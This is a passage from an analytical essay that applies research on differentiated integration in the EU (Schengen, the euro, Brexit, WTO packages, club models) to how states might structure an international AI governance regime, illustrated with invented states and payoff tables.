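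The rules for starting an agreement can change these incentives. If the first version of the agreement took effect only once all ten states had joined, a state that refused would lose 7 instead of saving 2, so all ten should join. However, one determined opponent could then block the agreement for everyone. A threshold of four avoids that, but leaves four insiders with 1 each and six outsiders with 4 each. In a formal model in *Flexible Integration*, the economist Bård Harstad found that letting members opt out works better when they differ greatly and the externality is small. The best of the rules he considered combines a minimum number of participants with a threshold for mandatory participation.

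### Which AI benefits insiders can withhold

Market access comes closest to an excludable network good, because members can close their market to outsiders and each new member makes it larger. But the EU's AI Act offers access to companies regardless of what their governments have signed. To attract governments, a regime would have to offer something that only a government can obtain, such as recognition of safety tests done in that government's laboratories.

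Shared test results have the same two properties. Arvia and Belmar can limit their findings on new models to other insiders, and every additional laboratory gives the group more to share. But they may not want to withhold everything. If Arvia finds that a model helps people attack hospital computers, keeping this from Dunmore leaves a gap through which someone could attack Arvia. A threat to keep a finding secret is therefore less believable when the finding is more dangerous.

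Insiders cannot exclude outsiders from the benefits of a lower risk of catastrophe. If the insiders stop a developer from releasing a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, people in Dunmore are safer too, although Dunmore has not signed or paid anything. Schimmelfennig points out the same problem in climate policy, where ambitious measures cost the participants money and benefit everyone else. The problem may be worse for AI, because outsiders also gain investment if developers move risky work to avoid strict rules, as in the last column of the table.

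The theory is least useful for explaining agreements that protect rights within a country. A ban on social scoring protects a country's residents whatever other countries do, so other states have no benefit to offer or withhold. Governments may still join such a ban out of conviction or for their reputation, but the theory considers only material benefits and doesn't cover those motives.

A regime can also combine a commitment with a benefit for members. A state that would lose 2 by accepting a safety commitment would gain 1 overall if membership also gave it test results worth 3. This gives the state a reason to join only while it can't get similar results elsewhere. If a rival organisation ran its own testing network, access to test results could divide states into two blocs, each internally cohesive.

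### How the theory fared in Europe

Kölliker first tested the theory on four policies. Three produced excludable network goods and, by his account, succeeded: the single currency, the Schengen area and the Dublin Convention, which determines which country must handle an asylum claim. The fourth, tax harmonisation, had proved extraordinarily difficult, as the theory predicts for a common-pool problem. The 2006 book extends the test to five policy areas and 15 cases from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. In their 2012 review of the field, Holzinger and Schimmelfennig considered it the most comprehensive study of the subject and reported that its cases support the theory overall.

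Schengen is the clearest case. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig summarise an earlier analysis by Thomas Gehring that explains how it attracted outsiders. Once the founders had fixed the rules, other governments could get passport-free travel only by accepting them. Stricter checks at the area's outer border also put those that stayed out at a greater disadvantage. These pressures worked on governments that already wanted something close to the Schengen rules.

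Two important cases did not fit the theory. The countries with opt-outs from the euro never joined it, and Britain joined the EU's social policy agreement because its government changed, not because the policy attracted it. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig attribute both exceptions to the theory's assumptions, which leave out ideology and domestic politics. These are the factors most likely to matter in agreements about values.

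The later growth of the euro area fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because most of the newer members were legally required to adopt the euro. They would have been expected to join even if no country had found it attractive.

The Dublin rules show that a good can attract members but later fail to secure their compliance because it distributes its burdens so badly. The rules normally gave responsibility for asylum seekers to the country where they first applied, which in 2015 meant mostly Greece and Italy. Schimmelfennig describes a system close to breakdown, with front-line states that could neither stop unauthorised arrivals nor house so many people.

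Leading groups can also move further from the positions of the states they hope to attract. Suppose five states prefer AI testing rules with a strictness of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and decide by majority. They will probably settle on 6, the middle position. If the two most reluctant states opt out, the middle position becomes 8. The state that preferred 4 might have accepted 6, but to join now it would have to accept 8. Christian Jensen and Jonathan Slapin found this effect in a formal model, according to Holzinger and Schimmelfennig. It can occur even with an excludable good, one that insiders can withhold from outsiders. A regime that relies on attracting outsiders should therefore limit how far insiders can tighten the rules before others have had a chance to join.

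### Decisions, officials and compliance

In *Differentiated integration in the European Union*, the introduction to a special issue of *European Union Politics*, Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and de Vries (2023) pointed out that scholars had concentrated on why states differentiate and knew less about how differentiation affects institutions and public opinion. They proposed judging those effects by efficiency and legitimacy.

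CIDOB's *Policy Recommendations for a Differentiated Union* (2025), which draws on a large European research project, concludes that some differentiation can improve how the EU makes and carries out policy, but that the EU needs corrective measures to make it more democratic and sustainable. This conclusion does not specify how much differentiation would be too much.

Informal cooperation seems to soften the legal divisions. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig describe research by Rebecca Adler-Nissen, which found that Danish and British officials kept some influence in areas covered by their opt-outs because colleagues were used to seeking consensus. A study by Daniel Naurin and Rutger Lindahl found that staying out of the euro had not harmed the reputations of Denmark, Sweden and Britain. SWP's *Prospects and Pitfalls of a Strategy of Differentiated Integration* (2013) likewise credited informal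 forums and observer seats for outsiders with preventing a split until then.

Outsiders also rejoin parts of policies they have formally declined. Genschel, Jachtenfuchs and Migliorati mapped opportunities for this across policies and countries in *Differentiated integration as symbolic politics* (2022). They argue that states with opt-outs often have practical reasons to rejoin by other means, and that insiders have good reasons to help them. Denmark's cooperation agreement with Europol is an example. An AI regime could similarly let a state that declines the reporting duty send and receive urgent warnings. But if partial access is too generous, the regime loses the excludable benefit that was supposed to attract the state.

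Differentiation has done little to repair policies that members already share. Schimmelfennig examined four crises, over the euro, asylum, Brexit and the rule of law, and found that none led to a new division of members. Burden-sharing is especially hard to make optional because the states with the lightest burdens leave first. If only countries that wanted to pass on asylum seekers joined a relocation scheme, they would just move people among themselves. In an AI regime, a duty to train poorer members' inspectors would face the same problem, because the rich states that have to pay for it would be the first to decline.

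Refusing exemptions can also reduce compliance. A government that can't obtain an opt-out may accept a burdensome rule and then ignore it. Holzinger and Schimmelfennig therefore recommend studying exemptions together with non-compliance. A regime with no exemptions might be less cohesive in practice than one that openly records a few.

### What voters think

Scholars have disagreed about how differentiation affects public support for the EU. *From causes to consequences* (Vergioglou and Hegewald, 2023) describes one view that differentiation makes people less hostile to the EU because it respects national choices, and another that it creates different classes of citizens and may alienate EU supporters whose country stays outside.

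The two researchers tested this with decades of Eurobarometer surveys, the EU's opinion polls. One of their methods compares a country with a weighted mix of other countries in which support for the EU had followed a similar path. Any gap in support that opens after a decision on an opt-out is the estimated effect of that decision. Support rose when a country obtained an opt-out or entered a policy from which it had been excluded. It fell when the EU refused a requested opt-out or kept a country out of a policy it wanted to join.

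So voters seem to react more to whether their country got what it asked for than to differentiation itself. This fits an earlier finding, cited by Malang and Schraff, that differentiation increased democratic legitimacy when people could decide on the opt-out themselves. A concession may still annoy voters in other countries, and support for the EU is only an indirect sign that a government will comply with EU rules or remain a member.

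In *Mapping public support for the varieties of differentiated integration*, Schuessler, Heermann and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 12,000 people in eight EU countries in early 2021 about what they supported in principle. Supporters of a "core Europe" outnumbered opponents by 25 percentage points overall, and outnumbered them in every country. About 45 per cent of respondents also agreed that members should generally be able to pick and choose policies, while 27 per cent disagreed. Net support for picking and choosing ranged from almost +50 points in Poland to below zero in Germany and Ireland.

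Both ideas were popular, but supporters of EU membership tended to like a core and dislike à la carte, while Eurosceptics leaned the other way. *A blessing and a curse* (De Blok and De Vries, 2023) found a similar division in data from 2004 to 2018. Support for differentiation had grown, but it largely followed people's existing ideology, so De Blok and De Vries warn that differentiation could entrench old disagreements instead of resolving them.

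The survey is less informative about multi-speed participation. It asked whether countries that are ready should go ahead "without having to wait for the others", and a slight majority said yes. The question did not mention whether the others would ever catch up, so a supporter of any of the three models could agree. After allowing for other differences, Schuessler and colleagues found that people in France, Greece and Italy were 12 points less likely to agree than those in the other five countries. Earlier researchers had attributed such a gap to fear of being left behind after the euro crisis.

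### Did exemptions push Britain out?

Britain is the only member state to have left the EU, and it had more exemptions than almost any other. One reading is that these exemptions made leaving easier. Britain did not use the euro and still checked passports at its borders, so leaving disrupted less than it would have in France. In the estimates Schimmelfennig cites, losing Schengen would cost at most 0.2 per cent of GDP a year even in the most pessimistic case, while a euro breakdown would cost about a hundred times that figure even in the most optimistic. Britain's opt-out from the euro had therefore removed what was probably the strongest practical obstacle to leaving.

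Britain's existing exemptions from EU rules may also have led its politicians to think they could realistically get more. In January 2013 David Cameron promised to renegotiate Britain's membership and hold a referendum, partly to appease opponents of the EU in his own party. In November 2015 he asked for an exemption from the aim of "ever closer union" and for limits on free movement, including a four-year wait before EU workers could claim in-work benefits.

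On the other reading, the exemptions delayed the exit. British doubts about membership predated them, as the country held its first referendum on leaving in 1975, long before it obtained an opt-out from the euro. Without that opt-out, Britain would probably have blocked the Maastricht Treaty or faced a crisis over membership in the 1990s. Cameron most needed a concession on free movement, where Britain had no permanent exemption. In 2004 it had even chosen not to apply the temporary limits on workers from the new eastern members, though most of the older members did.

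The other governments offered Britain an "emergency brake" on in-work benefits and lower child benefit payments for children living abroad, but both measures would have applied to every member. According to Schimmelfennig and Tekin, they also promised to write the principle of differentiated integration into the treaties. British voters still chose to leave the EU in June 2016. This fits Vergioglou and Hegewald's finding that refusals reduce support, although one referendum with many causes can't confirm it.

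Denmark is the best available comparison. It had similar opt-outs from the EU for a similar length of time and did not leave, so such exemptions are not enough to cause an exit, though they may have made one easier in a country that already wanted to leave. The view that exemptions delayed Britain's exit explains more of the evidence, because it accounts for both Denmark's continued membership and Britain's long-standing doubts. But both countries received exemptions because their voters were sceptical, and there is no way to observe what a sceptical Britain would have done if it had been refused them.

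No other member state followed Britain out of the EU. Schimmelfennig and Tekin attribute this to the EU's united and hard line in the exit talks and to the economic damage in Britain. *International Unions*, a formal model inspired by Brexit, supports the logic of the hard line, because a union in the model survives changes in its members' preferences better if it restricts what leavers can keep. This lesson applies only partly to AI, because a regime can stop sending test results to a state that leaves but can't take away the protection that the remaining members' safety rules provide.

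Demands for exemptions can spread even if no member leaves. The Loop's *Differentiated membership, strategic necessity, and the risk to ever-closer union* warns that members might "opt down", giving up some of their rights in return for fewer obligations, and mentions a Dutch government's interest in withdrawing from parts of EU migration policy.

### What each model predicts

The multi-speed model predicts that every outsider will eventually join. New EU members' temporary exemptions mostly ended on time, which is the strongest evidence for any of the three models, but it is better evidence that binding promises work than that a leading group attracts outsiders. The prediction also depends on insiders admitting states once they qualify. The research on public support suggests that cohesion will suffer when insiders keep a qualified state waiting, as they did with Bulgaria and Romania.

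Under the multi-tier model, outer members should stay in the regime without joining the core. Of the two best cases, Denmark stayed in the EU but Britain left. Members can move between tiers, but only slowly. Denmark's 2022 vote on defence was the first referendum to end one of its opt-outs. An outer tier seems most likely to last when its members chose it and still have a great deal to lose by leaving.

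For à la carte participation, the prediction of Kölliker's theory depends almost entirely on the type of good provided. It predicts that states will join arrangements whose benefits members can withhold from outsiders, and leave the rest to others. The EU's record does not really test this prediction, but AI regimes may provide the first good test. If governments could choose freely between a network for sharing test results and a burdensome duty to restrain dangerous models, the theory implies that the network would gain members much faster. If the duty gained members first, fear or conviction would matter more to governments than the theory allows.

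## Effects on bargaining power

A state's bargaining power depends largely on what it would be left with if the talks failed. *Grand theories, differentiated integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2019) attributes an advantage to governments that can live with the status quo when others badly want change, and to those with good alternatives when others need their partners. Gaps in wealth, the paper's rough measure of unequal power, were associated with more differentiation in EU treaties between 1992 and 2016, but explanations that added earlier exemptions or looked to national identity fitted the record better.

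Unequal participation can shift bargaining power among the members of a regime, between insiders and the outsiders affected by their rules, and between the whole group and everyone else, including AI companies. These shifts can conflict, so letting states choose their commitments may protect a small state from its partners but weaken all of them against a large AI developer.

### How a menu removes package deals

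Suppose that Arvia and Belmar, two of the invented states, are considering two commitments, each of which works only if both states join it. The first is to recognise each other's safety tests. Arvia exports AI systems and would gain 5, while Belmar would lose 3 because its testing firms would lose customers. The second is a duty to report serious incidents. Belmar imports most of its AI systems and would gain 5 from the warnings, while Arvia would lose 3 because its companies would have to write most of the reports.

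| What the two states accept | Arvia | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Neither commitment | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition of tests only | +5 | −3 |
| Incident reporting only | −3 | +5 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

If the two states can choose commitments separately from a menu, Belmar declines the first and Arvia declines the second, so neither gains anything. If they must take both or neither, each gains 2. This is a package deal, in which states accept commitments they dislike in return for others they want.

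The two governments could still promise to sign each other's preferred commitment. But if members can drop one commitment and keep the rest, Belmar could stop recognising Arvia's tests once it was receiving the incident reports. Belmar would then have 5 and Arvia −3, until Arvia stopped reporting too. Arvia can anticipate this and may refuse to sign at all. The promise is safe only if a state that drops one commitment also loses the other, which means members can no longer choose the two separately.

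A multi-speed regime keeps the package intact because every member eventually accepts both commitments, but the order matters. If recognition began in 2028 and reporting in 2032, Arvia would benefit for four years before it had to report, and Belmar would have to trust it to follow through. In a multi-tier regime, core members can trade concessions across every subject, while a state in an outer circle has fewer to offer.

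Packages can also be unfair. A package that gave Arvia 6 and Belmar −1 would have a larger total than the one in the table, but Belmar would refuse it as long as refusing left Belmar where it was before.

### The Tokyo Round codes and the single undertaking

In 1995, world trade rules became a package, whereas countries had previously been able to choose which of some agreements to join. Until then, the main agreement was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In the Tokyo Round of talks, which ended in 1979, governments added optional agreements, known as "codes", on subjects such as subsidies, product standards and government purchasing. The signatories were mostly industrialised countries. A developing country could decline every code and remain a GATT member, so participation was à la carte beyond the basic GATT obligations.

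Ria Kemper, a consultant who assessed the results for the World Bank, thought developing countries would harm themselves by staying out. They would lose the benefits that applied only to signatories, as well as their part in the committees that managed each code, which gave them a say in how world trade was run. Most stayed out anyway, which spared them the obligations but left others to develop the rules.

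The next round of talks produced the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the "single undertaking", which required members to accept nearly all the results together. According to the WTO's *Plurilaterals*, only four of the Tokyo Round agreements remained optional, on civil aircraft, government procurement, dairy products and beef. Members agreed to end the dairy and beef agreements in 1997. *The Transformation of World Trade* (Pauwelyn, 2005) noted that by 2005 all but two of more than thirty WTO agreements bound all 148 members.

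The package allowed a trade much like the one between Arvia and Belmar. Rich countries wanted rules on patents and services, while many developing countries wanted better access for their farm goods and textiles. Neither side had much reason to accept the other's demands on their own.

Weaker states gave up a good deal for this. India, for example, had to start granting patents on medicines themselves by 2005, which its law had not allowed for decades. Countries that had stayed out of the codes now had to follow amended versions of several of them, based on texts the signatories had shaped. Developing countries generally got extra time to comply but could not decline the obligations.

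They agreed partly because the alternative had become worse. The United States and the European Community accepted the new package and withdrew from the old GATT, so a country that refused the package would lose its existing deal with its largest customers. Similarly, Belmar in the earlier example would accept −1 if refusing meant −4.

Richard Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2003) explains how power can shape results in an organisation that decides by consensus. When governments bargain by the rules, the results are roughly balanced and leave everyone better off. If they instead use power from outside the rules, such as control of a large market, the results are lopsided and may leave some states worse off, even though nobody formally objected. Steinberg found that governments opened trade rounds by bargaining under the rules and closed them by using outside power. The closing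 matters more because it produces the binding rules.

The weaker states also gained. Pauwelyn notes that a government accused of breaking the rules could no longer block the case or the ruling, so a small country could win against a large one. But in December 2019 the WTO's appeals body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a losing government could again stall a case by appealing.

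Packages may also become too large to agree on. WTO members launched the Doha Round in 2001 on the same all-or-nothing principle and never completed it, because a dispute over farm subsidies could hold up everything else. An AI regime would probably do better with several small packages, each with something every signatory wants.

### How an inner club weakens a veto

Suppose Dunmore dislikes a proposed rule and the regime decides by unanimity. Dunmore gets 0 if nothing changes and −1 if it joins, so it uses its veto. Now suppose the other three states may go ahead without it, and this would leave Dunmore with −2, perhaps because companies would launch their products in the other three markets first. Dunmore now has to choose between −1 and −2, so it joins, although it would still prefer no rule.

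*Club-in-the-club* (Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues, 2012) models this threat formally. In the model, N members produce a common good, and each receives N times the lowest effort any of them makes. An effort of e costs a member c × e²/2, where c is higher for members that find the work harder. Under unanimity, the member with the highest c sets the effort level for everyone, at N/c. Some members may then form an inner club and work harder together for an extra benefit. A club of n members costs every member of the organisation λ × n, for instance because it diverts trade.

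Suppose ten members have costs of 1, 2, …, 10, and λ is 0.2. The member with the highest cost prefers an effort of 1, which gives it 10 − 5 = 5. If the other nine formed a club without it, it would lose 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and have 3.2 left. It will therefore accept a common effort of up to 1.6, which also leaves it with 3.2 (16 − 12.8). In general, the limit is N/c + √(2λ(N − 1)/c), where c is the highest cost. At 1.6, seven of the ten members are better off than at 1 and three are worse off, even though every member still has a veto.

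Two conditions are necessary. Members must be free to form the club without unanimous consent, because otherwise the reluctant member would veto it. The club must also hurt those who stay outside, because if λ were zero, the common effort would remain at 1. Dunmore would therefore welcome a club that restrained dangerous models, but would not join it.

The model sets a weak test for whether the threat is credible. It tests whether the last member would sign if the other nine had already signed, but not whether those nine would want to go on alone. In the example, a club of nine with an effort of 1.6 would leave only the four members with the lowest costs better off than if nothing had changed, so the reluctant member could reasonably suspect a bluff. The model partly allows for this, since it has another stable outcome in which no one signs and the original organisation continues.

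Majority voting would make the threat unnecessary, but it would leave the reluctant member worse off than a veto weakened by the threat. In the example, a simple majority would raise the common effort to 2, and the member with the highest cost would get 20 − 20 = 0, compared with 3.2 under the threat.

The organisation's membership also affects how much effort the threat can produce. *Widening and deepening* (Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues, 2008) suggested that less enthusiastic EU members had supported enlargement because it would frustrate deeper integration. In the example, the threat can produce an effort of at most 1.6. Adding an eleventh member with a cost of 15 would lower that maximum to about 1.25, whereas adding one with a cost below 10 would raise it to about 1.73. So a government that invites every country to negotiate an AI treaty may be acting out of generosity or may want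 a weak treaty.

Their main historical case is the euro. Countries with large debts or deficits, such as Italy and Greece, made painful reforms to meet the Maastricht conditions. Fear of exclusion may have driven those reforms, but so may a wish for the euro's benefits, and the outcome would look the same. The threat of exclusion also moved only governments that wanted to join, while Denmark, Sweden and Britain let the others go ahead without them.

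### Going it alone

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber described a harsher version in the book *Ruling the World*. A group has "go-it-alone power" if its members would gain from an agreement even when the others refuse to take part. The others may then join and still be worse off than before the agreement existed. The group only has to make the old situation unavailable, as the United States and the European Community did when they left the old GATT. It can do this without threatening the others or even wanting them to join.

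Gruber applied the argument to European monetary union and to NAFTA, the trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico. Canada and the United States already had a trade agreement, so Mexico risked losing investment if it stayed out. A later chapter, *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber 2009), adds that states that are least unhappy without an agreement also have more influence. Rosecrance's *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?* says Gruber's earlier book offers new insight into why states join institutions that seem to work against them, but disagrees with its explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

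Even if many governments sign on to a regime, each may have preferred the world before it existed, because signing shows only that a government preferred joining to the alternative it faced at the time.

Whether a group can carry out a threat to go ahead without another party depends on what the group would gain alone. Suppose Arvia, Belmar and Corland would each gain 3 from a rule if Dunmore joined. If they would still gain 1 each without Dunmore, they can go ahead, and Dunmore should believe them. If they would lose 1 each, Dunmore can wait, because they would have no reason to go ahead alone. Schimmelfennig points out that a small group may not save enough by pooling its resources to make the effort worthwhile.

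Bargaining power also depends on the law and on timing. In an existing organisation that decides by unanimity, a state that likes the present rules can block changes. A reluctant state therefore has more power before it agrees to a rule, because afterwards every other member can veto its request to do less. Denmark obtained its exemptions when the other members needed it to ratify the Maastricht Treaty. Britain asked for new ones in 2015, when its main threat was to leave. A government with doubts about one part of an AI treaty should therefore ask for its exemption before it ratifies.

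### Do outsiders lose their standing?

An outsider may also lose influence over subjects unrelated to its opt-out. During Sweden's 2003 referendum on the euro, the deputy finance minister, Gunnar Lund, guaranteed that the country would lose influence in every policy field if it voted "no". The reasoning was that other governments would see Sweden as a free rider and stop seeking alliances with it.

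In *Out in the Cold?*, Naurin and Lindahl (2009) tested this claim on Sweden, Denmark and Britain. They interviewed by telephone 618 officials who represented their governments in the working groups and committees of the EU Council, 130 in 2003, 231 in 2006 and 257 in 2009. More than 80 per cent of those approached took part each time. The interviewers asked officials which member states they cooperated with most often to develop a common position. The first country an official named got ten points, the second nine, and so on. A country's average score from the other countries' officials was its "network capital".

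The three outsiders did well, with Sweden fourth in all three years, Denmark close behind, and Britain in the top group with Germany and France. Austria, Ireland and Finland, which used the euro and had about as many votes as Sweden or Denmark, all ranked lower. Because the three outsiders were close allies of one another, Naurin and Lindahl repeated the comparison using only answers from euro countries. Sweden's score in 2003 was still more than twice Austria's. Officials from euro countries on the Economic Policy Committee even named Denmark and Britain more often than their colleagues in other groups did, though the committee supplied only 35 of the 360 answers.

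In 2003 the interviewers also asked directly whether being outside the euro affected cooperation. Of 129 officials, 102 saw no difference. But on the Economic Policy Committee only three of ten saw none, and five said it mattered on questions about the euro itself. Outsiders therefore kept their allies in general but lost some influence on euro questions, roughly as one would expect if they were not being punished for staying out.

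*Cooperation in the Council of the EU* (Johansson, Larsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test using surveys from 2015, 2018 and 2021, after the euro countries had built new institutions together and the number of outsiders had fallen. Across 2,214 ties between pairs of countries, using the euro made no significant difference to the strength of a tie, after allowing for size, economic system and government ideology. The average tie was worth about 3.7 per cent of a country's points, and the estimated effect of the euro was between zero and 0.3 percentage points. The margin of error is about one percentage point either way, so a modest advantage for insiders remains possible.

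Britain's score, by contrast, fell by 53 per cent between 2015 and 2018. The country was still a full voting member, but it had decided to leave. Officials seem to have cared much more about whether a country would remain a member than about whether it used the common currency.

Both studies measure contacts rather than results, and neither can show how popular Sweden would have been if it had adopted the euro. The British and Danish diplomats whom Adler-Nissen studied also worked to offset their opt-outs, sometimes in ways that deepened their isolation. A state with a small or inexperienced diplomatic service might do worse. The three countries also chose to stay out, so their record is weak evidence about states that others exclude.

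The finding about Denmark may not carry over to AI. Danish officials met the same colleagues week after week on farming, tax and the environment, and could be useful to them there. An AI regime that holds one summit a year offers few such chances. An outsider with no seat, like Norway when the EU votes on market rules, has to rely on comments and goodwill. An AI regime could reduce this disadvantage with little effort by letting outsiders attend technical meetings and requiring insiders to answer their objections in writing.

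### Bargaining with AI companies

States also join together because a group has more bargaining power with companies than each member has alone. Suppose a developer earns 1 from each of the four invented states, and a new testing rule would cost it 3 in total. If all four adopt the rule, leaving their markets would cost the developer 4, so it complies. If only Arvia and Belmar adopt the rule, leaving would cost 2, so the developer can credibly threaten to leave. The two governments may then drop the rule, even though all four states would have benefited from it.

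À la carte participation makes this outcome more likely, because a different and often smaller group supports each commitment. A core group that adopts rules together is in a stronger position if its market is large enough, as the EU's is. In a multi-speed regime, the latecomers' markets add bargaining power only once the rule applies there, although a company that plans ahead may take them into account sooner.

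The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the EU, China, American states and dozens of countries are writing incompatible rules, and that the companies that learn to navigate them will shape AI's future. This may be good advice for companies, but governments lose bargaining power when rules are divided, since a large developer can afford lawyers in every jurisdiction and can choose where to launch first.

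### States that host frontier developers

A state is hardest to pressure when it hosts the companies a rule is meant to restrain. If Dunmore is home to the leading developers, the other three gain little from adopting a rule on testing frontier models (the most advanced ones) without Dunmore. Their threat to go ahead is weak, and Dunmore may even gain if the rule drives more developers there. The United States, home of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is in roughly this position. It can write its own rules for these companies, or none, while most other governments can only set conditions for selling the companies' products.

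The international AI summits show that a declaration does little to change this. In 2023 the United States, Britain and China all signed the first declaration, at Bletchley Park in England. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

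The other countries went ahead, and the two that refused lost almost nothing, because the statement was not binding and gave its signatories no benefit they could withhold from those that stayed out. The United States' payoff from staying out was close to 0, not −2, so it had no reason to give way.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the United States and Britain endorsed the declaration, along with China and more than 80 other countries. The American endorsement does not show that the majority had worn down the American position, since Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration was again non-binding and relied on voluntary initiatives, and the simplest explanation is that almost all states, including those with excellent alternatives, can accept a declaration that requires very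 little of them. Good relations with India may also have encouraged governments to sign.

Other states have some leverage over host states. American developers want foreign customers, and the advanced chips they use depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. A group that included such suppliers would have more leverage than its size alone would give it, although using that leverage could provoke the host state to retaliate. States that dislike the terms on offer can also support a rival forum instead, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization.

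The United States' alternative to an agreement is also weaker on some subjects than on others. Staying out protects the freedom of American companies, but only other governments can restrain developers abroad, and China's cooperation would be especially valuable. A package requiring both countries to accept inspections of their most advanced models would give each something it cannot get alone. If a menu let either country decline inspections, the other would have little reason to accept them.

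## What membership means under each model

A member state of an organisation normally has four things that an outsider lacks: obligations, a vote on the rules, access to the benefits, and equal standing with the other members. Under uniform membership these come together, so there is no need to decide which of them makes a state a member. Under unequal participation, a state can have some without the others. Norway has obligations and benefits in the EU's single market without a vote, while Denmark votes on most EU laws but has declined some of the obligations.

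| | Multi-speed | Multi-tier | À la carte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | The same for all, after a delay for some | More in the core than outside it | Whatever each state has chosen, plus any floor |
| Votes | Ideally equal from the start | Core states decide core rules | Usually only on commitments the state has accepted |
| Benefits | Full once the delay ends | Fewer outside the core | Those attached to the chosen commitments |
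| Standing | Equal in the end | Ranked | Equal, but "member" means little |

In a multi-speed regime, a latecomer is a member that has not finished joining, and its standing is more secure the more certain it is that the delay will end. If Corland, one of the four invented states, knows that it will become a full participant in 2032, it can argue with the others as an equal in the meantime, but if its entry depends on their goodwill, it has a reason to keep quiet until they admit it.

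A lasting tier gives a state a settled rank. An outer state may have asked for that rank and be happy with it, but the core's decisions affect the outer state far more than its decisions affect the core.

À la carte participation does not rank members, but it makes the word "member" nearly meaningless. Members share the right to take up further commitments on the existing terms without asking permission. That right has some value, since an outsider would have to negotiate its way in. But a government could advertise its membership while accepting almost nothing, so the regime would need to publish what each member has accepted.

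### Domination and the right to stay out

The most serious complaint about lasting tiers is about domination. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a person is dominated if someone else can interfere in their life at will, even if they never do. The servant of a kind master is still dominated, because the master could change his mind. Erik Oddvar Eriksen and John Erik Fossum, political scientists at the University of Oslo, have raised a similar worry about states in a differentiated Europe.

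Suppose Arvia and Belmar, the core of an AI regime, decide that companies may sell AI systems in their markets only after a test in a laboratory that the core recognises. Dunmore's one AI company has to pay for a test abroad. Dunmore had no vote on the rule, but its company must follow it to sell in the core, and nobody there has to answer Dunmore's complaints. Dunmore's citizens still elect a parliament, but people they cannot vote out have already decided some of the questions it debates. Even if the rule is sensible, the objection remains that Dunmore has no control over whether the next one will be. This lack of control would be temporary in a multi-speed regime but permanent in a multi-tier one.

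Telle and colleagues add that permanent differences in status give parties hostile to the EU an easy slogan, "second-class membership", and so raise the risk that the union will break up.

Richard Bellamy and Sandra Kröger defend differentiation as a possible "fair scheme of cooperation" between democracies. As Telle and colleagues summarise their criteria, differentiation should help states provide common policies efficiently and should protect the ability of states and citizens to govern themselves. An opt-out that a country chooses for itself supports self-government because voters who don't want a policy don't get it. Telle and colleagues conclude that whether such an opt-out is temporary or permanent doesn't matter for self-determination. Uniform rules can also put a country under others' control, for instance when a majority outvotes it on how its police should work. Telle and colleagues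 cite Eriksen himself for the point that small states, which have less say under majority voting, may see differentiation as a way to keep their autonomy.

This reply works only if the country can later reverse its decision. Voters who opt out today also decide for those who come of age in 20 years, which is easier to accept if the later voters can opt back in. Denmark's defence exemption met this condition, since a referendum was enough to end it in 2022. If the participating countries can refuse to lift an opt-out, later voters may be unable to reverse it even when the rules formally allow them to.

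Consent also has limits, because a state can agree to live without a particular rule but can hardly agree in advance to every later rule that insiders will build on it. When Denmark secured its exemption from the single currency in 1992, nobody had proposed the banking union that euro countries set up two decades later. Bellamy and Kröger's defence therefore rebuts the claim that lasting tiers always mean domination, but it doesn't cover states that others have shut out, and it weakens as the core adds rules that affect outsiders who never voted on them. Letting outsiders speak at meetings reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because insiders can still ignore them.

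### How governments see their own standing

The theory predicts that governments will prefer temporary differences to lasting ones, and will prefer lasting differences they chose to lasting differences others imposed. To test both predictions, Telle and colleagues recruited researchers in all 27 EU states to search government programmes, leaders' speeches and parliamentary debates from 2004 to 2019 for phrases such as "two-speed Europe" and "core Europe". When a member of a governing party made such a reference, the researchers coded it as positive, neutral or negative. Each researcher then rated their country's overall view of each model from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and the project team checked the ratings against the written country reports.

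| View | Multi-speed (26 states) | Lasting differentiation (24 states) |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 4 | 6 |
| Neutral | 10 | 5 |
| Negative or very negative | 12 | 13 |

No state viewed both models favourably, and eight viewed both negatively. The average ratings were about 2.6 for multi-speed and 2.5 for lasting differentiation, so governments barely showed the expected preference for temporary differences. They seem to have regarded either model as second best to everyone doing the same thing.

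Size mattered more. Smaller states tended to prefer multi-speed, while the larger states among the older members were more favourable towards lasting differentiation. France and Italy supported it, perhaps because they could expect to be in any core, but Germany viewed it very negatively, as a danger to EU unity.

Countries with opt-outs were no keener on lasting differentiation than the rest. In June 2008, a week after Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty, Niall Collins of the governing party told parliament that second-class membership "in a slower lane" would be an "unmitigated disaster". Sweden, which had chosen to stay out of the euro, did view lasting differentiation favourably, but mostly because it wanted to be in the core. An opt-out can therefore respect a country's self-government and still make its politicians anxious about the country's standing.

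Imposed exclusion had a clearer effect. Romania and Bulgaria, then still waiting to enter Schengen, were the only states rated very negative on both models. Romania's president, Klaus Iohannis, said in 2017 that projects open to only some members must be transitional and exceptional. Croatia was also waiting, but its government viewed multi-speed favourably. Its prime minister, Andrej Plenković, attributed the wait to criteria that Croatia still had to meet, and the country had joined the EU only in 2013. Politicians apparently mind a delay much less when they believe their own reforms can end it.

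But the two countries are neighbours, joined the EU on the same day and were among its poorest members, so we cannot tell how much of their resentment came from exclusion and how much from poverty. The evidence from countries that did get in is also mixed. Estonian and Latvian politicians warmed to differentiation after their countries adopted the euro, while Lithuanian politicians remained hostile.

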